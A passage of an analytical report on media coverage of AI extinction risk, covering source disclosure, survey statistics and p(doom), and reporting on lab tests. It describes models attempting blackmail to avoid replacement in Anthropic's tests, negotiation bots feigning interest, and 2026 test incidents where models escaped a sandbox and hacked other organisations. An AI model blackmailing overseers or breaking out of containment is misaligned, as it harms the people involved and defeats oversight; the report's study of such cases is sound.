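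Nielsen is therefore mainly criticising optimism, but his argument also applies to extinction warnings, because both can start from an unchecked claim about a product's power. Loewinger gives an example in *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, a 2024 episode of the American radio programme On the Media. In April 2023 the CBS programme 60 Minutes told viewers that a Google system had taught itself the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's public documents listed Bengali text in the training data. Loss of control sounds plausible in large part because of the idea that machines acquire skills nobody gave them, and a reporter could have checked this claim before the broadcast.

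Other claims take longer to check. News programmes repeated OpenAI's announcement that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. The journalist Julia Angwin pointed out to Loewinger that OpenAI had compared the model with a group that included many people who had already failed the exam. An MIT researcher used a different comparison and put GPT-4 at the 48th percentile, but the peer-reviewed paper appeared about a year after the announcement. Later models have made arguments about that score seem dated, but reporters in 2023 could have asked whom OpenAI was comparing the model with.

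Angwin thinks journalists should assess the present and the recent past, not the future. If journalists followed that rule strictly, nearly all discussion of extinction would stay out of the news, including the sceptics' arguments. Angwin didn't quite follow it in the same interview, quoting with approval Yann LeCun's forecast that AI would take years to become as smart as a cat.

Nielsen admits that most of the research he cites predates the boom in generative AI. The University of Manchester study, which includes the first months after ChatGPT's release, found coverage more critical than people had assumed. The evidence supports Nielsen's complaint well for product news in the 2010s. There is much less evidence that it applies to extinction warnings, although neither the New York Times nor the Daily Mail tested the claim behind the 2023 statement when reporting on it.

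### Whether insiders forecast badly

Ball doubts that working in AI qualifies anybody to predict where it will lead. The strongest version of this claim is in the subheading of his September 2026 article in The New World, which says that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong and that working there makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". The article itself argues, more defensibly, that an insider's job often adds nothing to the argument. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, how AI could lead to extinction, he brought up a hacking incident that was already public. Ball remarks that he could have made up that story himself, since it needed no inside knowledge. He blames the interviewer for not asking whether Coxon had anything more, and doesn't accuse Coxon of insincerity.

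Ball also objects when people use a scientist's prizes to settle questions outside the scientist's field. The American senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's Newsnight that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen to such experts, and mentioned Hinton's Nobel Prize. Ball says viewers don't hear that Hinton also makes claims about AI and consciousness that cognitive scientists find exasperating. He applies the same standard to optimistic claims, such as the forecast by Demis Hassabis, another Nobel laureate, that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. Ball says this forecast stuns the people who develop drugs.

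The stronger claim, that insiders are worse forecasters, needs a comparison with outsiders. The mistakes already on record come from both groups. Hinton was working at Google when he gave 2070 as the earliest date for AI, a date he has since moved much earlier. Tomaso Poggio, who underestimated progress on describing pictures, was an academic at MIT. Yudkowsky, whose forecast about nanotechnology failed, co-founded a charity rather than an AI company. Two of the three underestimated progress, so a history of bad forecasts is not in itself a reason to expect less from AI.

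The best argument for quoting insiders is that they can see systems that outsiders cannot. Even critics of the hacking incident relied on insiders' accounts. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blamed OpenAI for switching off safeguards and leaving the model a route to the internet. Outsiders could learn these details because OpenAI's researchers, and an agency the company commissioned, had described what happened. This access makes insiders witnesses to what a model did in a test, but it gives their predictions about the end of civilisation no special authority. A reporter can separate the two by asking insiders whether they saw what they describe or expect it to happen.

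### The worldview called TESCREAL

Torres is more concerned with sources' beliefs than with their salaries. TESCREAL, a term Torres coined with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies.

| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind |
| Extropianism | An especially optimistic form of transhumanism that began in the late 1980s |
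| Singularitarianism | Machine intelligence will soon outstrip ours, and people should help to bring this about safely |
| Cosmism, in its modern form | Intelligence should spread through the universe and remake it |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason much better; the movement grew up around LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should do the most good they can per unit of money or effort |
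| Longtermism | People who may live in the far future should count heavily in today's decisions |

According to Torres, the seven share a vision of the future in which humanity builds superintelligence, re-engineers itself into one or more new species and colonises the universe, where trillions of digital people live in simulated worlds. Torres says the main AI companies were founded to bring this about, and that profit became important only after ChatGPT. Many people who warn about extinction hold the same vision and fear mainly that a badly made AI would ruin it. When they talk about "safe" AI, readers will probably imagine human life going on much as before. Torres thinks that success on these terms would also lead to the end of our biological species, and that a journalist who doesn't know this can't ask about it.

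Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019 and tells readers so at the start. That gives Torres unusually direct knowledge of its ideas, but a former believer may also judge a movement more harshly than a stranger would. Torres was also once a friend of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027". The article names Kokotajlo among the people the media should stop treating so uncritically.

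Torres defines Bostrom's term "existential risk" too narrowly in saying that it essentially means anything that would prevent the cosmic utopia. Bostrom's 2002 definition, as Horváthová quotes it, is an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This covers ordinary extinction, which a person can dread without wanting to colonise anything. But the definition refers to intelligent life from Earth, not to human beings, so human extinction might not count as an existential catastrophe if people left worthy machine successors. Few newspaper readers would guess that, which supports Torres's argument that reporters should ask sources what they mean.

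The acronym has weaknesses, however. It puts people who are working against each other under one label. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, while Musk is trying to build it. Torres presents TESCREAL as a history of ideas, which can include rivals, but readers learn little about what either man wants done from a label that covers both. Torres also says that every major company in the race emerged directly from the movement. That is hard to reconcile with the history of Meta and Alibaba, which were huge commercial businesses before they joined the race. Plenty of people also fear AI without sharing the movement's vision, which includes settling other galaxies. One example is Hinton, who became famous for his work on neural networks.

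### Shared circles, and the reply to the critics

Josh Marshall, founder of the American political site Talking Points Memo, came to a related conclusion without using the acronym. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published there in October 2026, he observed that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are "simultaneously ubiquitous" among the people who develop AI and the people who sound the alarm about it. News stories often present these two groups as opposing camps. If many of them learned to think about AI in the same places, then a company head and a campaigner who agree that superintelligence is near are not independent sources.

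Marshall draws more careful conclusions than many critics. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, an earlier column for Talking Points Memo, he told readers that he lacked the technical knowledge to judge whether AI is dangerous. He called the popular versions of these ideas absurd and said that their influence on the people predicting disaster gave him pause. But he added that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine", using his own abbreviation for the three movements. Whether a system will resist being switched off depends on how it works, not on what its critics believe about the distant future.

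The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write "AI 2027", gives the fullest reply to suspicions about company motives. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that experts who don't work for AI companies are just as worried as those who do. He cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He also names people who left companies at a personal loss. Kokotajlo, for instance, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

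Bengio is the better of the two examples. Alexander says neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, but a few lines earlier he says Hinton quit a job at Google. Hinton has been independent only since 2023. The argument is still strong against the idea that the warnings are merely a sales pitch, but it is weaker against Marshall, because a person can own no shares in an AI company and still have absorbed the ideas of the people who do.

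In October 2013 Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic, took part in a discussion of AI safety strategy with Yudkowsky and others, the record of which runs to 62 pages. Alexander uses it to show that Amodei was worried years before he had an AI company to promote. The discussion also supports Marshall and Torres's description of a small circle, since it included both a future company head and the best-known campaigner against such companies. A reporter could fairly mention both facts when quoting either man.

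Critics of the warnings have backers too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the online attacks on people who warn about AI, including the accusation that their campaign was "bought-and-paid-for". He accepts that well-funded groups are also trying to spread the warnings and deserve scepticism. LeCun, the sceptic reporters quote most readily, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander. A story that discloses a campaigner's donors but describes LeCun only as a Turing Award winner misleads readers.

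### What reporters should disclose

The most basic disclosure is where a source works, including any second job or recent former job. Brennen and colleagues studied 300 academics, and the 49 with industry ties received most of the press mentions. A reporter can disclose such a tie in a few words, as in "a professor who also works for Google".

Share ownership matters separately from employment, because people can keep their shares after they leave a company. A former employee who still owns shares may lose money by criticising the company, which makes the criticism more credible, but may also gain if the company comes to look uniquely powerful or responsible. Reporters should ask sources whether they own shares, and tell readers if a source won't answer.

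When a story quotes someone from a charity or institute, readers need to know who funds that organisation, especially when the story quotes several institutes that share donors. Matteo Wong gave similar information in The Atlantic in August 2026 by naming the AI companies that had partnered with one source's safety organisation. Donors sometimes fund the journalism as well, and readers need to know that too.

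When journalists quote someone's forecast, they should include a record of that person's earlier forecasts and the date each was due. If the person has never made a testable forecast, that is also worth mentioning briefly.

Reporters should describe a source's expertise in relation to the claim being quoted. Hassabis, who won his Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, is a good source on AI in biology. But most accounts of extinction depend on how governments respond to a crisis, and he has no special training in that. An arms control expert might, but reporters rarely quote one in these stories.

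A source's beliefs are harder to handle. Calling someone an effective altruist or a TESCREAL adherent may tell readers little and invite them to dismiss the person. It is fairer for reporters to ask what outcome the source would count as a success, and to print the answer if it would surprise readers. Readers need to know if a source would welcome the replacement of humans by machines, because that person means something unusual by "safe".

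A 500-word news story has no room for all of this about every source. The reporter can choose the details relevant to the claim, such as an executive's shares in the company if the claim is about how powerful its product is, or a campaigner's past forecasts if the claim is about when the world will end.

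## How probabilities of extinction are reported

Reporters often reduce an expert's view of the danger to a single percentage. The most famous example is the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction. It comes from a survey question that only 162 people answered, half of whom said 10% or more. The question also covered outcomes other than extinction, and similar questions produced lower numbers.

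### What the researchers were asked

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In the summer of 2022 it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML, and 738 (17%) replied. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for that category was 5%. Some 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

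One smaller group, chosen at random, also estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another such group estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause this.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six conferences and journals, and offered each of them $50. It added a version of the question limited to the next 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18,459 invitations reached a working address and 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%.

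| Question | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean | 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming machines outdo people at every task | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% | 51% |
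| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% | 41% |

The median probability was higher for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI than for one caused by AI advances in general. The first can't be more likely, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that the gap was due to chance, since different people answered each question, or that a more specific scenario feels more probable. The gap reappeared in 2023 with far more respondents, which makes chance a weaker explanation.

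AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, defends the survey's methods. In it, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote that she had run another round in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon".

### One set of answers, three headlines

Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance of extinction and answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50%. The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 103%, so the mean is 10.3%. Four of the ten, or 40%, answered at least 10%.

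A newspaper could therefore print "Researchers put extinction risk at 5%", "Average researcher sees 10% risk of extinction" or "Four in ten researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction". All three headlines come from the same answers, but the last two sound much more alarming. Leaving out the one person who said 50% would cut the mean to 5.9% and leave the median at 5%. Answers in real surveys are skewed in the same way, because nobody can answer below zero while a few people answer very high. That is why the mean answer to the 2023 question about AI advances is three times the median.

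### How the numbers changed in print

The claim about half of researchers reached a large audience on 24 March 2023 through a guest essay in The New York Times, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when "half the engineers who built it" say there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone. They then wrote that over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had taken part in a survey, and that half of those surveyed gave a 10% or greater chance of extinction or similar disempowerment.

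Of the 162 people who answered the question about control, 81 said 10% or more, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in a remark quoted in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. A reader would take the essay's wording to mean at least 350 people. The essay also left out the condition about control. The median answer to the broader question about AI advances, which is closer to the essay's wording, was 5%, so fewer than half can have answered 10% or more. The respondents had published at two conferences, and some were students, so many of them had no part in building the leading companies' systems. The plane analogy also leaves out disempowerment, because everyone on the plane dies.

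The columnist Ezra Klein was more careful in the same newspaper that month. His column, reposted as Friendly Letter's *Ezra Klein on AI*, quotes the question about control word for word and gives its median of 10%. But in that passage he doesn't mention how few people answered, or that the median for the broader question was half as high. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in the magazine Jacobin that "nearly half" of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. The passage, reprinted in Lovely's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, seems to combine the 48% from the "extremely bad" question with the wording of another question.

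The 2023 survey made news in January 2024, and this time coverage focused mostly on its median. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median of a very wide range of answers as a shared view. Its opening sentence gave a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", although the median for the question about control was 10%. IFLScience called the 5% the "mean prediction", but the mean was 16.2%. Later that year, Pillay (2024) wrote in a TIME profile of Grace that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise AI safety research, whereas 70% of the survey's respondents wanted it prioritised more than it was.

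Sceptical coverage can also exaggerate. The Scientific American headline *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* states as fact a claim that the line below it qualifies with "may have been".

### Criticisms of the survey, and the replies

*The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business*, a Techdirt article by the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt (2023), listed "dubious survey stats" among the ways of frightening people about AI. She objected that only 149 people had answered one extinction question and 162 the other. The 162 were about 4% of the people invited. The Swedish writer Mathias Sundin made a similar case in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a Warp News fact-check aimed at Harari, Harris and others.

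The objection is sound against the New York Times essay but weaker against the survey, because AI Impacts deliberately gave each question to a random subset of respondents, and in 2023, 51% of a much larger group answered the control question with 10% or more. Techdirt also thought it no coincidence that the survey hadn't appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In October 2025, the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published both the 2022 and 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

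Most of the people invited never replied, and their views may differ from those of the people who did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI researchers, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because many reflected an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions didn't include a mechanism by which people might die. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation and suspects that junior people and people keen to be heard are more likely to answer.

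Grace replies most fully in the AI Impacts FAQ, where she argues that a 15% response rate is respectable for such a large mailing and that a larger survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, had a response rate of only 4%. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any questions reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the extinction questions.

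Her team also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave a higher median risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the result.

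The most persuasive check is the median among people who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which was also 5%. These people are unlikely to have answered out of a passion for the subject, so this is good evidence that worried activists didn't produce the headline figure. But the figure also partly reflects the guesses of people who had hardly considered the question, so "experts say" is a generous description. The people who had thought about it most gave somewhat higher numbers.

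Wording is a more serious problem. In 2023, researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but they put the same odds on every occupation being automatable 69 years later, by 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how they were asked. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies that someone who meant a tiny fraction of 1% would probably have typed 0 or 1 rather than 5.

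Expertise in AI also does not make someone good at forecasting, as Grace and her colleagues acknowledge. In 2023 the researchers they surveyed thought AI would need 22 years to have an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals. By October 2026 OpenAI had released a collection of AI mathematics, which the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman cites in an essay about the future of the profession (Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). This is another case of experts greatly underestimating progress.

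Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both major donors to MIRI, paid for the research. Grace says that such work is easy to fund and that much of the money goes to respondents, so her team has little reason to please anyone. The weakness she concedes most readily is that the questions combine extinction with disempowerment. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind, and she thinks literal extinction may account for a small share of the probability.

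### p(doom)

News reports give even less context for individuals' figures. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It expresses a degree of belief, unlike an airline's accident rate, which is calculated from records of past flights. There are no such records for civilisations that have built superintelligence, so two people can look at the same evidence and give 1% and 50% without either making an arithmetic error.

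People can still test personal probabilities by checking many forecasts together. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred different events a 10% chance, roughly ten of them should happen. Nobody has a record of tested forecasts like this for AI catastrophes.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed several of these probabilities in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Klainerman's notes include two more, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio's.

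| Person | Figure | Event | Date or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given |
| Yoshua Bengio, in 2023 | 20% | "It turns out catastrophic" | None given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | None given |
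| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, reportedly | Human extinction | Within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

These estimates can't be ranked by how worried each person is, because they measure different things. Amodei's 25% may include disasters that most people would survive. Hubinger's 10% covers only ten years. If that risk recurred every decade, the chance of extinction by the 2120s would be about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Williams's figure depends on what governments do. If he thought there was an even chance of rules that removed the danger completely, his overall estimate would be half that figure, or 35%.

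Reported estimates vary even for one person. Axios gives Hinton's as 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) takes 50% from a list on Wikipedia. Without the date and wording of each statement, a reader can't tell whether Hinton changed his mind or answered a different question. Scholars also misreport estimates. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents Toby Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of human extinction by 2100.

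Reporters like p(doom) because it fits in a headline, makes any two experts look comparable, and lets them convey how worried someone is without explaining or assessing the argument. Axios used a version of the plane analogy, in which a Boeing safety chief warns of a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, but also told readers that in a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The analogy represents the stakes fairly but misleads readers about the evidence, because they will assume that the safety chief's estimate is based on measurement.

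### Forecasting tournaments and newer surveys

In a forecasting tournament, participants predict the same precisely worded events, and the organisers score the predictions as the results come in. Ezra Karger and colleagues held one in 2022 that included "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on other questions. Grace and colleagues report each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100: 0.38% for superforecasters, 2% for specialists in nuclear and biological risks, 3% for AI experts, and 4.75% for general experts on existential risk.

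The AI experts' 3% is not far from the surveys' 5%, especially as it excludes disempowerment. The superforecasters' figure is about an eighth of the AI experts'. Superforecasters have the better forecasting record, though on shorter-term questions, while the AI experts know more about the technology. Scoring the forecasts can't settle which group is right, because the outcome won't be known until 2100 and nobody would survive extinction to reward a correct prediction. A story that quotes only the surveys of researchers leaves out the people whose forecasts have been tested most. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, put the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

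Newer surveys show how much the results depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event, before it began, almost the same question that researchers had been asked in 2023. The attendees' median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not typical, and AI had also advanced a great deal between the two surveys.

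Researchers can sound more optimistic when asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks than when asked for the probability of extinction. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a large survey from the summer of 2024 in which 54% of AI researchers saw more benefits than risks and 9% saw more risks. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results from 2023, when 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but nearly half of those respondents still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

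*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) could easily lead to another misleading headline. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030 if things continued as usual. But "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the risks included inequality and environmental harm. The headline "experts see 10% chance of AI catastrophe" could make readers think of extinction.

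*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a November 2026 paper, reports 241 models' answers to the AI Impacts question. Models trained on years of articles about p(doom) may be repeating what they have read, so the 10% figure shouldn't count as another expert opinion.

### Reporting such a figure accurately

A reporter can describe the 2023 result correctly in two sentences: "Of the 1,321 AI researchers who answered, 47% saw at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, and 15% of those invited took part." The most useful third sentence would probably give the superforecasters' much lower estimate.

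*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for halting the race to superintelligence, so an alarming number would help its case, but it still reports its figure accurately. It cites the 38% from the "extremely bad" question, quotes the category and states the assumption that AI will outperform people at every task.

A reporter who quotes an individual's p(doom) needs to ask what event the person means, by when, and on what assumptions, and then print the answers with the number. The reporter should also ask how the person arrived at the number. If it came from a gut feeling, "thinks extinction is unlikely but a serious possibility" may be more accurate than "10%".

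## How laboratory tests and security incidents become headlines

Laboratory tests and security incidents give reporters firmer material than a p(doom) estimate, because anyone can usually check the story against a published account of what happened. In two well-known cases, from 2017 and 2023, the central claim in the coverage was false. Since 2025, the body of such stories has mostly been accurate, and the exaggeration has come in headlines, opening sentences and the choice of verbs.

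### Facebook's chatbots and the Air Force's drone

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, June 2017) described chatbots that Facebook had trained to bargain over books, hats and balls. The bots learned from 5,808 negotiations between people and then practised against another bot. The paper reported in one sentence that when both bots in a pair kept learning, their messages drifted away from ordinary English, so the researchers let only one of them learn.

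Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017), by Indian fact-checkers, traces how the story spread. On 14 July the website Co.Design correctly reported that Facebook had decided to make its bots use plain English. Two weeks later another site, Inquisitr, reused some of the bots' garbled dialogue in a story that evoked Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, an Indian news agency cited Tech Times, and much of the Indian press relied on the agency.

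In 2017, The Telegraph ran the headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", as Kahn (2026) recalls in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*. The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian channel declared an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on 31 July, because changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI. Reporters could have found something unsettling in the paper's introduction, where Lewis and colleagues wrote that the bots had learned to feign interest in a worthless item so they could "compromise" by giving it up later.

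The drone story had a better source, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In May 2023 he told a London conference about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator told it to hold fire, he said, "it killed the operator". The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary that called this a "simulated test". The programmer Simon Willison copied the passage to his blog on 1 June and later added that the test was a thought experiment (Willison, 2023).

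Vice corrected its version three times in eleven hours. On the evening of 1 June, its editors put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that nobody had died. Just before 1 a.m. they changed the story again because the Air Force had denied running any such simulation. At 7:30 a.m. they added a statement from the society that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical from outside the military, though Hamilton still thought the outcome plausible.

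Vice's reporter took more care than the 2017 copyists and asked Hamilton's unit for comment, but received no immediate answer. The story rested on one man's talk, with no test report or date for the test. Waiting a day for the Air Force to respond would have prevented the error. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) cites a BBC report that several defence and AI experts were very sceptical from the start.

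### The blackmail test of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a technical report on a new model's abilities and test results. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It was instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. According to the result Willison quotes, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values.

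The system card also described such extreme behaviour as "rare and difficult to elicit". This is compatible with the 84% figure, which is the share of runs in one scenario that Anthropic built to provoke bad behaviour, while "rare" describes the model's conduct in general. A story that reports only one of these makes the behaviour seem either habitual or a fluke, depending on which it leaves out.

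The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, gave no hint of a test, but the article explained that the company was fictional, that the model could only choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement, and that with more options it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to managers. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) likewise mentioned the fictional emails only in the text. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened with the claim that the model could blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it", though the experiment did not measure fear. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) included the setting in a seven-word headline, so lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving it out.

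In June Anthropic published a fuller study of 16 models from several companies. In the main version, the researchers told each model to serve American interests, then showed it emails in which its company took a different direction and planned to replace it that afternoon. They used other emails to rule out alternatives, such as having colleagues change the executive's mind, which had already failed, or reaching his superiors in time. They ran each version 100 times per model.

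| What the model faced | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with its goal, and replacement | 96% | 80% | 0% |
| Replacement only | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of runs in which the model attempted blackmail*

No model attempted blackmail when the researchers removed both pressures. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, a large drop that still left the rate high. Anthropic admitted that it had repeatedly revised the scenario to make two of its own models misbehave. It also warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model may use the affair simply because the emails mention it, just as an audience expects a gun shown on stage to be fired.

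In one experiment, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether its situation was real before acting. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in an evaluation. This counts against the claim, often made by sceptics, that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, but Anthropic cautioned that what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

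Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported for Fortune that Anthropic had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. But she also reported that all the leading models behaved similarly and that the lowest rate was 79%. In fact, four of the 16 models, including GPT-4o, had rates of 15% or less. The mistake can be traced to Anthropic's study, which opened with a chart of five popular models, the lowest at 79%, and put the chart of all 16 much further down. A company that wants careful coverage could start by putting the full range in its summary.

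Anthropic said it published the results to warn people before such behaviour appeared in real use, where it knew of no cases. It released its code so that others could repeat and improve the tests, and argued that AI developers should disclose how they test for such risks. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, agreed about disclosure and added that the public needs to understand what the results mean. Lurid coverage makes this harder, because it makes a company that tests or publishes less seem safer than one that reports its failures. Some critics suspect that companies publish frightening results partly as advertising, but that motive wouldn't change what the tests measured.

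Some of the human terms reporters use for AI come from researchers. In November 2025 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* retold the story of Claude's attempted blackmail, and an Anthropic researcher, Joshua Batson, described patterns inside the model that his team had identified as "panic". CBS News did tell its audience that Claude has no thoughts or feelings, and that a retrained version no longer attempted blackmail. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares studies of AI "scheming" with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. It criticises both for attributing too many human traits to their subjects and relying too much on anecdotes. A reporter can therefore quote a scientist accurately on a model's panic and still pass on a doubtful interpretation.

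### The intrusions of 2026

In the summer of 2026 companies began reporting harm to real systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face that Matteo Wong described in The Atlantic. On 30 July Anthropic reported three intrusions by Claude models. On 4 August the AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own testing, and Meta confirmed another the next day.

All of these happened during cybersecurity tests, in which developers switch off some of a model's usual safeguards and ask it to attack a target to see what it can do. The models reached the internet in different ways. OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment by exploiting an unknown flaw. Anthropic's models had an internet connection that nobody had meant to give them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had allowed access on purpose. "Escaped" therefore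 describes the first case well but not the others.

Meta blamed its incident on a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, the company that ran the test, and added that the model had then exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. The Associated Press (AP) report appeared under two different headlines. The version credited to Ortutay (2026), *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, continued with "adding to worries about bots going rogue". A Florida television station ran the report as *Meta says its AI model hacked another company due to 'misconfiguration'* (AP, 2026). Readers would probably blame the model after seeing the first headline and the people who set up the test after seeing the second.

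Other outlets divided in the same way. TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* claimed that Meta had admitted its model "went rogue", a phrase that does not appear in the statement AP quoted. Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, attributed the hack to a "blunder" by the testing partner. CNN's headline, "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing", and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) were more accurate than either. Both mentioned the testing and described the act without suggesting a motive. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), a CNN report, also had a sober headline, but its summary began "Add Meta to the list of companies with AI agents going rogue".

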